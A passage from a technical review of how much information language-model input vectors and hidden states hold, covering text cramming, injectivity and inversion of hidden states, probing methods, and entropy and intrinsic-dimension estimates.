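*Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) shows that trained vectors can also make frozen models produce hundreds of correct tokens in a single forward pass. The input is one trained vector followed by many copies of a second trained vector, and the model predicts one token of the text at each position. With only one trained vector, the method couldn't produce more than a single token. One of the two vectors can be shared across many texts, so the two probably have different functions.

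The texts produced in one pass were about half as long as those the models could recite token by token. Some loss is expected, because the model no longer receives the true earlier tokens and has to get the whole text from the vectors and the positions. Texts the model had written were no easier to produce in one pass than other texts, even though a model's own writing is especially predictable when it generates token by token. The one-pass method therefore doesn't seem to benefit from predictability, which allows longer texts in token-by-token recitation. Larger Llama models could produce longer texts in one pass, but larger Pythia models could not.

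### Wrong from the first word

Even at 99 per cent accuracy under teacher forcing, the remaining errors can ruin a recitation. Tarasov and colleagues repeated the original procedure on Llama-3.1-8B with texts of 1,568 tokens and got 99.96 per cent of the tokens right under teacher forcing. When the model instead continued from its own output, always taking its most probable token, it got only 40 per cent right on average. The standard deviation was 49 percentage points, which suggests that the model reproduced some texts almost completely and others hardly at all. In two other sets of runs, the average was about 1 per cent or less.

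The errors cluster at the start. In one set of runs, the model got 99.1 per cent of tokens right under teacher forcing, but it got the first two wrong for every text. After a wrong first word, the model is continuing a different text from the one the vector was optimised for. The loss weights all 1,568 tokens equally, so it puts little pressure on the optimiser to correct the first two. Tripling their weight reduced errors at the first token from 100 per cent of texts to 28 per cent, but the second token was still wrong in 96 per cent.

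*Progressive cramming* requires every token to be correct. The optimiser first finds a vector that produces the first token, then starts from that vector to find one that produces the first two, and so on. It stops when it can't get a new token right within 1,000 steps, or after 10,000 steps in total. On Llama-3.1-8B, the texts it reconstructed without errors under teacher forcing averaged 1,438 tokens (standard deviation 380). This is only a little shorter than the original result of 1,568 tokens, so that result doesn't depend on the one per cent of errors it allowed.

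Even these vectors don't always work when the model generates freely. If the model predicts every token correctly given the true earlier tokens, it should reproduce the whole text. Tarasov and colleagues list free generation as 100 per cent accurate in their main comparison, but report 68.5 per cent for ordinary generation in an appendix. The optimiser stops as soon as the right token has the highest score, however small its lead. Software that generates one token at a time splits up its sums differently from software that processes the whole text at once, so the last bits of the scores differ, as they did when Thinking Machines Lab varied the batch size. If two scores are nearly tied early in the text, the model can then choose the wrong token. Calculating in 32-bit precision didn't help, but making the two procedures add in a consistent way restored most of the lost tokens.

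A safety margin also makes free generation more accurate, but it shortens the recited text. Tarasov and colleagues required the right token to lead the runner-up by a set amount, and gave extra weight to tokens that fell short. Free generation became fully accurate, but the average length dropped to 700 tokens. With a larger margin and no extra weighting, 97 per cent of tokens were right and the length was 1,251. Some of this loss may come from the limit on optimisation steps, but the loss also fits Shannon's result that noise lowers capacity.

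### Many vectors for one text

Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for the same 64-token passage, each from a different random start. The vectors for one passage were often as different from each other as from the vectors for other passages. Every straight line between two working vectors passed through vectors from which the model recited the passage with errors.

Tarasov and colleagues compared vectors optimised from the same starting point with different step sizes. Two vectors that both reproduced the text perfectly were about one and a half times as far from each other as from their starting point. The directions in which they had moved were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Gemma-3-4B. Within a single run, about 83 directions accounted for 99 per cent of the movement in a 4,096-dimensional space, but the full set of vectors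 that reproduce the text spreads out in many more directions than the optimiser's path.

This redundancy uses up part of the nominal capacity. If a billion vectors produce the same text, 30 of a vector's bits only distinguish it from the others and carry no information about the text. Nobody has counted how many vectors produce a given text, so we can't say how much of the unused 93 per cent this redundancy explains.

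Many different vectors can make the model recite the text, but only a small region around each one also works. Tarasov and colleagues took a two-dimensional slice through the space of vectors and measured the area in which the model still got over 90 per cent of the tokens right. This area shrank by a factor of about a hundred between the start and end of a run, as the text approached the maximum length the vector could produce.

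Cherniuk, Sushko and colleagues (2026), in *CoRoVA*, ran into the same problem when they tried to train a small network on crammed vectors. The network was meant to turn a piece of program code directly into a vector that a language model could read. Small changes to a crammed vector often made the model produce completely different text, though the researchers don't say how small the changes were. The same text could also have widely separated vectors, so the network had no consistent pattern to learn and could only memorise a small set of examples.

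Crammed vectors therefore behave more like a compact code than like a sum of feature directions. *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) studies the pairs of vectors used for one-pass generation, with the aim of having a network predict them for new texts. This will only work if those pairs are more regular than the single vectors Cherniuk and colleagues used.

### One layer reads 97 tokens

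A crammed vector's nominal capacity doesn't depend on how many layers the model has, so Tarasov and colleagues shortened a model to test how much the length of the recited text depends on the model itself. They kept only the first few layers, trained the shortened model briefly on web text so that it could predict words again, and ran progressive cramming. The table gives the average number of tokens that each shortened model recited perfectly under teacher forcing.

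| Model (layers in total) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B (24) | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |
| SmolLM3-3B (36) | 20 | 39 | 114 | 300 | – |
| Qwen3-4B (36) | 79 | 147 | 192 | 421 | 512 |
| Qwen3-8B (36) | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 97 | 184 | 400 | – | 1,438 |

Llama-3.1-8B could recite 97 tokens with one layer, an information gain of 545 bits, and 1,438 tokens with all 32 layers, a gain of 4,391 bits. The vector had the same capacity in both cases, so the limit is how much the layers can extract from it.

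Tarasov and colleagues describe capacity as rising steadily with both depth and model size. The increase with depth is large and consistent for every model except SmolLM2-1.7B, which recited more with eight layers than with all 24. With two or four layers, it also recited more than every larger model in the table. The shortened models got additional training on web text and the full models didn't, which may explain why the full SmolLM2-1.7B did worse than its eight-layer version.

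The width test used three SmolLM2 models, each cut down to eight layers. The 576-wide model could recite 42 tokens, the 960-wide model 85, and the 2,048-wide model 429. The information gain per number in the vector rose from 0.44 bits to 0.99, so the total gain grew faster than the width. Wider layers also have many more weights for reading the vector, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the vector's size.

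Training matters too. Five of the models that Kuratov and colleagues tested have about a billion parameters and a width of 2,048, but their information gains on books range from 713 bits for OPT-1.3B to 2,120 for Llama-3.2-1B. A larger model, Pythia-2.8B, gained slightly less than Pythia-1.4B. Mamba models, which have no attention, follow the general pattern, and Mamba-1.4B gained 1,600 bits. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that a low percentage could indicate that a model needs more training. This use of the measure is doubtful as long as changing the optimiser can nearly triple a model's result.

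A frozen model can recite text even when its layers are random. Tarasov and colleagues randomised the layers of SmolLM2-1.7B, keeping only its trained embedding table and the matching output table, and the model recited 148 tokens. When they instead randomised only the output table, it recited 34. Successful recitation is therefore not evidence that the layers between the tables have processed the text's meaning.

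### Reciting a text without being able to use it

Adding a crammed vector to a prompt can lower a model's accuracy even when the prompt also contains the original text, which suggests that the vector doesn't give the model the text in a form it can work with. Tarasov and colleagues tested this on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short description. They crammed each description into a vector, then gave the model both the vector and the description. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9 to 40.8 per cent, counting only descriptions that it could recite perfectly. On easy science questions from another benchmark, ARC, it fell from 63.5 to 43.3 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

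Without the original text, the model does worse still, even though it can recite the questions from the vectors. SmolLM2-1.7B chose the right HellaSwag ending 34.6 per cent of the time when it had only the vector, compared with more than 52 per cent when it had only the text. On the harder ARC questions, it scored 22.9 per cent from the vector alone, about what guessing would give.

An unfamiliar vector does little harm by itself. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that the model answers after seeing five worked examples, putting a random vector in front of the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 63.2 to 62.7 per cent. A vector crammed with the five examples lowered it to 48.1. When the question was crammed in as well, the model produced no valid answers, so its accuracy was zero. That result may be weaker evidence about the model's understanding than it seems, because the vector was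 optimised to make the model write out the examples and the question from the beginning, and a model that does exactly that won't give an answer.

To find where the damage occurs, Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the crammed vector in selected layers. The vector receives between 20 and 60 per cent of the total attention in some layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B the layers where it receives the most are late ones. Blocking any one of those late layers changed almost nothing, but blocking just one of the earliest layers sharply reduced recitation accuracy. When they blocked the layers one after another from the bottom, HellaSwag accuracy returned to its normal level after only the first several, while recitation accuracy collapsed. Blocking from the top had little effect on HellaSwag until they reached the early layers. They found the same pattern in Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

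So the early layers take in both the information for the recitation and whatever disrupts the other task. The high attention in later layers is a side effect. Blocking the early layers restores the model's performance on the other task by removing the text, but it doesn't give the model a way to use what the vector holds.

Tarasov and colleagues conclude that cramming shows how easily an input vector can steer a model, and that it isn't evidence of dense, meaningful storage. They are right that it isn't evidence of meaningful storage, but steering the model still requires information. A model that can recite any of a huge number of random word lists needs a different vector for each, so each vector must carry enough bits to identify its list. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the same vector holds thousands of bits of usable information when the model is reciting but very little when it is answering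 questions.

The training objective may be partly responsible, since it rewards only recitation. Tarasov and colleagues ran a small test of this on SmolLM2-1.7B. They crammed 32-token passages and let the model continue past the end of each one. Another language model judged 8 of 16 continuations coherent, compared with 10 of 16 when the optimiser had also kept the hidden vectors in the first five layers close to their usual directions. This difference is too small to be conclusive.

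## Reading information out of ordinary vectors

A crammed vector holds whatever information an optimiser could store in it. In ordinary use, a model's input text limits how much information its hidden vectors can hold, however wide they are.

### Three hundred bits from a hundred tokens

As noted earlier, the text fully determines the hidden vector if the arithmetic is reproducible. If $X$ is the text up to some position and $h$ is the hidden vector there, then $H(h \mid X) = 0$. The mutual information between them is then

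$$I(X;h) = H(h) - H(h \mid X) = H(h) \le H(X)$$

The inequality holds because the model may turn two texts into the same vector, but it never turns one text into two different vectors.

A good language model can encode ordinary prose in about three bits per token, so 100 tokens carry about 300 bits. A hidden vector in Llama 3.1 8B has a nominal capacity of 65,536 bits, equivalent to about 22,000 tokens of such prose. The 100 tokens would take up less than half a per cent of that capacity.

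The limit also applies to the 128,256 next-token probabilities that the last hidden vector determines. Anyone with the weights and the text can calculate them, so they add nothing to the vector's entropy.

Entropy is an average over a source of texts, so the limit changes with the source. A hundred tokens picked at random from the vocabulary carry about 1,700 bits. A test set of 1,000 equally likely prompts has an entropy of just under 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the prompt. This is true however long the prompts are.

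### Different texts, different vectors

A hidden vector carries all the information in the text if no two texts produce the same vector. Mathematicians call such a function *injective*. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability one, every text up to a given length has its own final hidden vector at the last position. This holds even though normalisation and attention can both give the same output for different inputs.

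The proof compares two texts, $s$ and $s'$, across all possible settings $\theta$ of the weights. If $r(s;\theta)$ is the last vector for $s$, the squared distance between the two vectors is

$$g(\theta) = \left\| r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \right\|^2$$

This function is *real-analytic*, which means a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a thin curve on a sheet of paper takes up no area. One setting of the weights that gives the two texts different last vectors is therefore enough to show that the function is not zero everywhere. If the texts differ in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues find such a setting by making the last vector depend only on that token's embedding and position. If the texts differ earlier, they can set one attention head to attend almost entirely to the first position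 where the texts differ.

Random starting weights then have zero probability of giving the two texts the same vector. The number of pairs of texts is finite, so the probability that at least one pair shares a vector is also zero. Training doesn't change this, because a step of gradient descent almost never shrinks a region of weight settings to zero volume.

The theorem assumes real numbers of unlimited precision and analytic activation functions, which include GELU but not ReLU. A follow-up paper, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025), extends it to the vectors at every layer and to other smooth training methods. Von Strauss also points out that the proof does not cover clipping or low-precision updates, and that the weights on a real computer form a finite grid. A set with no volume can still contain many points of such a grid.

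The theorem can't hold exactly in bfloat16 for long texts. A vector of 4,096 numbers can hold at most 3,862 tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B accepts much longer texts, so some longer sequences must share a vector. Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, though, so this doesn't make it likely that two real documents share a vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues searched for such cases, which they call collisions. They compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and program code, about five billion pairs in all, and found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, and found no collisions among what they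 count as more than 343 billion pairs per model.

But a model could lose most of a text and still pass these tests. Suppose its vectors kept only a random 64-bit checksum of each text. The expected number of collisions among five billion pairs would be less than one billionth. Even a 40-bit checksum would probably produce none. The lack of collisions is therefore consistent with the theorem, but also with vectors that hold only a few dozen bits of a text containing hundreds.

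Von Strauss did find collisions after rounding the vectors themselves. With 8 bits per number there were none, but with 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. His prompts came from 100,000 texts. Telling those texts apart takes only 17 bits, and the rounded vector could nominally hold 16,384. He used a single scale for each layer, set by the layer's largest number, so a few extreme values made the steps very coarse for all the others. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit weights, but coarse weights can still produce finely graded vectors.

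### Full information in every layer

If every text has its own vector, knowing the vector leaves no uncertainty about the text, so $H(X \mid h) = 0$ and

$$I(X;h) = H(X) - H(X \mid h) = H(X)$$

The same is true of any property $Y$ of the text, because the vector determines the text and the text determines the property. The vector for "in" in the invoice sentence would therefore contain the date in full, as well as the number of times the letter "e" has appeared and whether the fourth word has an even number of letters. By von Strauss's extension, layer 1 would contain these facts as fully as layer 32.

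The theorem also applies to an untrained model with random weights. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, or a fact that determines the next token from one that doesn't affect it. In the hypothetical eight-number vector, mutual information would include all the information about the day of the month, even though the model prints only the month.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find information, the information is still there, which is correct under their assumptions. The failure can still be informative, because it shows that this kind of probe can't extract the information, and the model's later layers may have the same difficulty.

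### Recovering a text from its vectors

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a text exactly from its hidden vectors at all positions in one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens from the vocabulary until the model produces a matching vector. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. A text of $T$ tokens takes at most $T \times |V|$ trials, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, instead of the $|V|^T$ needed to try every possible text. The method tolerates errors in the vectors smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate vectors.

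SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from the small model GPT-2, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour, so SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try next. With a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 50 prompts of ten tokens and tried about 270 of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary at each position.

A text can be recovered perfectly even if no single vector holds all of it in readable form. Given the earlier tokens, each vector only has to identify its own token, which takes at most 17 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues use the vectors at all positions, and leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the vectors at all positions, and treats the remaining difficulty as computational.

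Researchers had already recovered short texts from single vectors, though the vectors came from embedding models of the kind used in search. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues trained one network to guess the text from its vector and another to improve the guess. The second network receives the target vector, the current guess, the guess's vector and the difference between the two vectors. It writes a new guess, the embedding model turns that into a vector, and the process repeats.

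One round of correction recovered none of the 32-token texts exactly, 20 rounds recovered 40.2 per cent, and the strongest setting recovered 92 per cent. How much information a reader can decode from these vectors therefore depends heavily on how long the reader searches.

How much text can be recovered also depends on how predictable it is. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five rounds of correction. From OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related instructions and 24.5 per cent of general ones. They suggest that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may account for some of the difference, though they didn't test this. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) describes a defence that adds noise to the stored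 vectors, lowering their noise-limited capacity.

### Five per cent of 512 tokens

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, tested how much text could be recovered from single vectors in ordinary language models. He froze a model, took its last-layer vector at the last position, and trained a second network to write out the whole text from that vector alone. The texts were web pages cut to a fixed length. The table gives the percentage of tokens that the second network got right.

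| Frozen model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 40.2 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7 | 12.7 | 6.6 | 5.6 |

With 512 tokens, almost none of this success depends on what the frozen model learned. In the same test, recovery was 4.7 per cent from a small transformer with random weights and 5.0 per cent from one trained to predict the next token. Texts about mathematics, which are less varied, were easier to recover from BERT large, at 9.6 per cent.

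The size of the vectors doesn't explain these low scores. Badger also trained small networks as *autoencoders*, which compress a text into one vector and then reproduce it. One of these, a transformer with vectors of only 512 numbers, correctly reproduced 95.4 per cent of the tokens in texts of 256 tokens.

Another possible explanation is that the second network did not learn to read the vectors well. To check this, Badger froze an autoencoder, discarded its decoder and trained a new one from scratch. For texts of 512 tokens, accuracy fell from 43.3 per cent to 33.5 per cent. So the method misses some information, but far too little to explain a score of 5 per cent.

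Accuracy can still underestimate what the second network learns from the vector. If the vector indicates that a text is about law, "court" becomes more likely at many positions without becoming the top prediction at any of them. Cross-entropy captures such changes, and it was about 0.62 bits per token lower with the trained transformer than with the random one, or 317 bits over 512 tokens. This total may greatly overstate the information in the vector, because the second network predicts each token separately. One bit about the topic can lower the cross-entropy at hundreds of positions, and the total counts that bit each time.

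Badger argues that next-token prediction does little to train a model to pack a text into its last vector, since the next token usually depends on only a few earlier ones. He also notes that practically every model maps each text in any ordinary collection to a different vector. He therefore calls a model invertible only if someone can find the inverse with a feasible amount of computation, which he sets at about 96 hours on one type of data-centre chip. By that standard, the last vector of an ordinary language model is far from invertible for long texts, even if Nikolaou and colleagues are right that it identifies the text.

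### Why mutual information is hard to estimate

Since the theorem's assumptions don't hold exactly, researchers might want to measure the mutual information instead. Counting how often each value occurs is a good way to estimate the entropy of a source whose values repeat often, such as a die. But hidden vectors from different texts almost never repeat, so every vector in a sample occurs once. For $N$ samples, counting then gives exactly $\log_2 N$ bits (18 bits for 262,144 samples), whatever the true entropy is.

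Looking for rare repeats helps only a little. A sample of 262,144 vectors contains about 34 billion pairs, so a source with $2^{35}$ equally likely values would produce about one repeat. A source with 50 bits of entropy and one with 500 would both produce none, so counting repeats couldn't distinguish them. Finding a repeat from a source with 300 bits would take about $2^{150}$ samples.

Treating nearby vectors as the same value doesn't solve the problem. Dividing the range of each number into just two parts gives $2^{4{,}096}$ cells for a vector of 4,096 numbers, and nearly all of those cells stay empty. With coarser cells, vectors do fall into the same cell repeatedly, but the estimate then depends on the choice of cells, as von Strauss's 4-bit rounding illustrates. An estimate of several hundred bits therefore has to rely on assumptions about the structure of the vectors.

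Xu and colleagues' measure, usable information, avoids this difficulty by fixing both a property $Y$ and a family of readers. If the property has only a few values, such as the twelve months, its entropy is easy to estimate by counting. The researcher trains a reader from the family on some of the vectors, then measures its average cross-entropy on vectors it hasn't seen. The entropy of the property minus this cross-entropy is a lower bound on the usable information, because another reader from the family might have a lower cross-entropy. It is also a lower bound on the mutual information.

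The width of the vector doesn't affect how precisely we can measure this average. If the cross-entropy typically varies by one bit between examples, we can measure the average to within about 0.01 bits using 10,000 examples. A wider vector makes it harder to train a good reader, but Xu and colleagues prove that a limited sample is enough if the family isn't too flexible.

Results for different properties don't simply add up. A vector that reveals the month provides 3.6 bits about the month and 2 bits about the season, but only 3.6 bits in total, because the month determines the season. A long list of successful probes therefore doesn't show how much information a vector holds in total.

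### Probes and control tasks

A probe learns from examples, so some of its success may come from what it has learned rather than from how the model represents the property. To separate the two, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict it. No model could have learned these tags beforehand, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

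They then compared each probe's accuracy on the random tags with its accuracy on real parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and called the difference the probe's *selectivity*. With vectors from ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, non-linear probes learned the random tags nearly as well as the real ones. Their high scores on parts of speech are therefore weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Linear probes did about as well as non-linear ones on the real tags but much worse on the random tags.

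The comparison can also change which layer seems to represent a property better. Probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but they were much more selective on the second.

The vector contains the random tags too, in terms of Shannon information, because it identifies the word and the word determines the tag. Control tasks therefore test whether a probe can find a property easily, without memorising a long list of separate cases, rather than whether the vector contains the information.

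Even a selective probe may find something the model doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as tense couldn't help with the answer. Probes could still recover the property from the models' vectors. Much of this information came from the models' pretrained word embeddings rather than the training task. In artificial tasks, probes did considerably better than chance even when the property was random noise in the data.

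To find out whether a model uses a property that a probe can decode, researchers have to remove or change that property in the model's vectors and see whether the output changes.

### An entropy ceiling below 700 bits

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* tries to estimate the total entropy of hidden vectors without choosing a property in advance. Its estimates for Llama 3.2 1B level off as the preceding text gets longer, and all stay below 700 bits.

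The binary autoencoder multiplies each vector of 2,048 numbers by a learned table to get 8,192 numbers, which it calls channels. It replaces every negative channel with 0 and every other channel with 1, then tries to rebuild the original vector from these zeros and ones. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, and penalises both high entropy and correlation between pairs of channels. If channel $i$ is 1 for a fraction $p_i$ of the texts, the full entropy of all the channels, treated as independent, is

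$$\hat{H} = \sum_{i=1}^{8{,}192} \left[ -p_i \log_2 p_i - (1-p_i)\log_2(1-p_i) \right]$$

The paper prints only the first of the two terms, which alone would give half a bit for a channel that equals 1 half of the time. Its estimates are correct for artificial data with a known entropy, so the calculation may well have included both terms.

Each estimate uses 262,144 texts, so a direct count could give at most 18 bits. A higher estimate can still be correct. If 700 fair coins are independent, 262,144 throws of each are enough to measure how often it lands heads, and adding the coins' entropies gives the correct total of 700 bits. But the sample can't confirm that the channels are independent. The training penalty applies only to correlations between pairs of channels, and three channels can be uncorrelated in pairs even if one of them always shows whether the other two match. Adding their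 entropies would then give three bits, although together they carry only two.

This error makes the estimate too high for the binary code. But the code doesn't capture everything in the vector. In a related compression test that stored only the most informative channels, the rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity between 0.68 and 0.86 with the originals. At 0.8, the rebuilt vector's direction accounts for only 64 per cent of the original's squared length. The rest could contain many bits, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the entropy of the hidden vectors.

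The test on artificial data was also relatively easy because its vectors had the structure that the estimator assumes. They were sums of up to 512 independent yes-or-no features with perpendicular directions, so the test didn't cover estimates between 512 and 700 bits.

A second test used the language model itself. The researchers built random sequences of $r$ tokens from only two possible tokens, so each set of sequences had an entropy of $r$ bits, and estimated the entropy of the resulting hidden vectors. They expected at most $r$ bits, because the model might discard some of the sequence, and report results consistent with this. But if every sequence has its own vector, as Nikolaou and colleagues argue, the true entropy is exactly $r$ bits, and any shortfall would be an estimation error. The researchers acknowledge that this test can't serve as a strong benchmark.

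The same argument applies to the ceiling. At three bits per token, a text of 1,024 tokens contains about 3,000 bits, and under the injectivity theorem its last vector has the same entropy. An estimate that levels off below 700 bits would miss more than three quarters of that entropy. The theorem also implies that all layers have the same entropy, but the estimates are higher in deeper layers.

The estimates don't level off simply because the autoencoder reaches its own maximum, though, since it has 8,192 channels at every layer and the estimates level off at different heights in different layers. More likely, the autoencoder records a difference between vectors only if it is large enough to affect the rebuilding error, so information about distant tokens may remain in differences too small for it to record. Nikolaou and colleagues' distances also suggest this, since the closest vectors in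 Llama-3.1-8B are hundreds of times farther apart in the last layer than in the first.

On this reading, the ceiling reflects how much large-scale variation the model's vectors have. This may matter for how the model works, because later layers might also miss very small differences. But this reading contradicts the paper's interpretation of the ceiling as a limit on how much information the layer can carry. Repeating the test with random sequences of more than 1,000 bits would show whether the estimate also levels off when the true entropy is known to be higher.

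The paper reports a similar result for prompts that ask whether a film review is positive or negative. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered the estimated entropy of the last vector, even though the longer prompts contain more information. The researchers conclude that the examples help the model by removing irrelevant information. The estimates would also fall if the examples only made the vectors more alike, so that the differences between reviews remained but were too small for the autoencoder to detect.

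## The geometry and features of trained models

The binary autoencoder mostly records large differences between hidden vectors. Researchers more often study those differences by estimating how many directions the vectors vary in. Published estimates for language models are mostly below 40, even for vectors of 4,096 numbers. These low estimates don't show that the vectors hold little information, because a number of dimensions can't be converted into a number of bits. Sparse autoencoders, which break each vector into features, come closer to a count in bits, though they leave part of the vector unexplained.

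### Effective rank

Suppose we collect the hidden vectors from many texts and find the direction in which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. This gives a list of variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, called the spectrum. The *effective rank* summarises how many directions share the variance. One common version, the participation ratio, is

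$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The effective rank $r$ is $d$ if the variance is equal in all $d$ directions and 1 if it is all in one direction. For variances of 8, 1 and 1, $r$ is 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variance is in one direction.

Another version treats the shares of variance as probabilities and calculates their entropy. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.92 bits, the same as if the variance were spread evenly over $2^{0.92}$, or about 1.9, directions. Although this entropy is in bits, it measures only how evenly the variance is spread, not how much information the vectors carry about a text.

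Both versions count straight directions. If the vectors lie on a circle, they vary equally in two directions and have an effective rank of 2, although a single number, the angle, specifies each one. The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to specify a vector within the set, which is 1 for a circle.

### Comparing the two nearest neighbours

Most estimates of intrinsic dimension use the distances between neighbouring vectors. The TwoNN estimator needs only the distances from each vector to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and to its second nearest, $r_2$. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) applied this estimator to transformers.

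If the vectors are evenly spread around a point, the number within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. On a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours, and in ten dimensions it multiplies the number by 1,024. The ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ therefore exceeds a value $x$ with probability

$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}$$

On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first in half of all cases. In ten dimensions, this happens once in 1,024 cases. The average of $\ln \mu$ is $1/d$, so the estimate from $N$ vectors is

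$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}$$

An estimate of 20 means the second neighbour is typically about 5 per cent farther away than the first. A later method, GRIDE, compares more distant neighbours, such as the 64th and the 128th, because noise can easily change which vector is nearest.

These estimators assume that the vectors around each point are evenly spread, at least as far as the neighbours used in the estimate. When the dimension is high, even the nearest neighbour is far away, so the assumption fails and the estimates are too low. Schulte and Rügamer (*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, 2026) tested estimators on sets of known dimension and found that the underestimate grows sharply as the true dimension rises.

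### A peak in the middle layers

Valeriani and colleagues mainly studied transformers trained on proteins and images. In three protein models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the estimate rose to about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the layers. It then fell to between 5 and 7 in all three, even though their widths range from 480 to 2,560. In three image models, it peaked at about 25, 28 and 32.

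In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found a similar peak in intrinsic dimension in five language models whose hidden vectors have 4,096 dimensions. They used sets of 10,000 sequences, each 20 tokens long, from books, web text and Wikipedia, and took the hidden vector at the last token of each sequence. The estimates were on the order of ten. In four of the models, they rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20 of 32, while in OPT-6.7B the peak ran from layer 17 to layer 23. Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia it grew during training.

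More recent work has found similar values in other models. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports estimates between 5 and 38 for open models with widths from 768 to 4,096. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), the peaks of six models fall between about 19 and 22, or 1 to 3 per cent of their widths. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the middle peak again in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, three of which weren't in Cheng and colleagues' earlier study.

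Researchers have interpreted the peak differently. Valeriani and colleagues found that the layers just after it best grouped images by class and proteins by evolutionary family. Cheng and colleagues found that language models become good at grammar and meaning tasks during the peak, and argue that the model first processes the meaning of the text there.

### What the estimates respond to

The choice of texts can change the estimated intrinsic dimension as much as the model does. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared Qwen3-8B's vectors for nouns and prepositions. They first used 10,000 samples of each, which included more than 2,600 different nouns but only about 43 different prepositions. The nouns had a clearly higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer. When they instead used 25 different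 words of each type, with 400 samples per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

Vectors for the same word tend to cluster, so an estimator's result depends on whether its neighbourhood stays inside one cluster. In this comparison, GRIDE used neighbours up to the 128th. The average preposition appeared about 230 times, so all 128 neighbours could be the same word in different contexts. The average noun appeared about four times, so almost all its neighbours had to be other nouns. The preposition estimate therefore described how a word's vector varies with its context, while the noun estimate described how different nouns are arranged.

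Osman and colleagues derive the point at which this changes. With $N$ samples divided equally among $n$ words, a neighbourhood of $k$ vectors must include other words once

$$n \ge \frac{N}{k}$$

For 10,000 samples and 128 neighbours, the change comes at 78 words. Osman and colleagues tested eleven datasets with between 1 and 10,000 different nouns, and the change came where the formula predicted in all eight models. The middle peak appears on both sides of the change, so the choice of words doesn't seem to explain the peak. A second, sharper peak in the late layers appears only in datasets close to the change, and they consider it an artefact. Vectors of the same word are less tightly clustered in those layers, so a neighbourhood that contained a single word in earlier layers begins to include others.

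Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection. They prove that the true intrinsic dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. Nearly all the operations in a neural network stretch distances by at most some fixed factor $L$, so everything within a distance $r$ of a vector ends up within $Lr$ of that vector's new position. The true dimension describes how quickly the share of the data within $r$ of a vector falls as $r$ shrinks to zero, and limited stretching can't make it fall faster. For language models the true dimension is zero in every layer, because the texts are separate points and a small enough ball around any vector contains no others.

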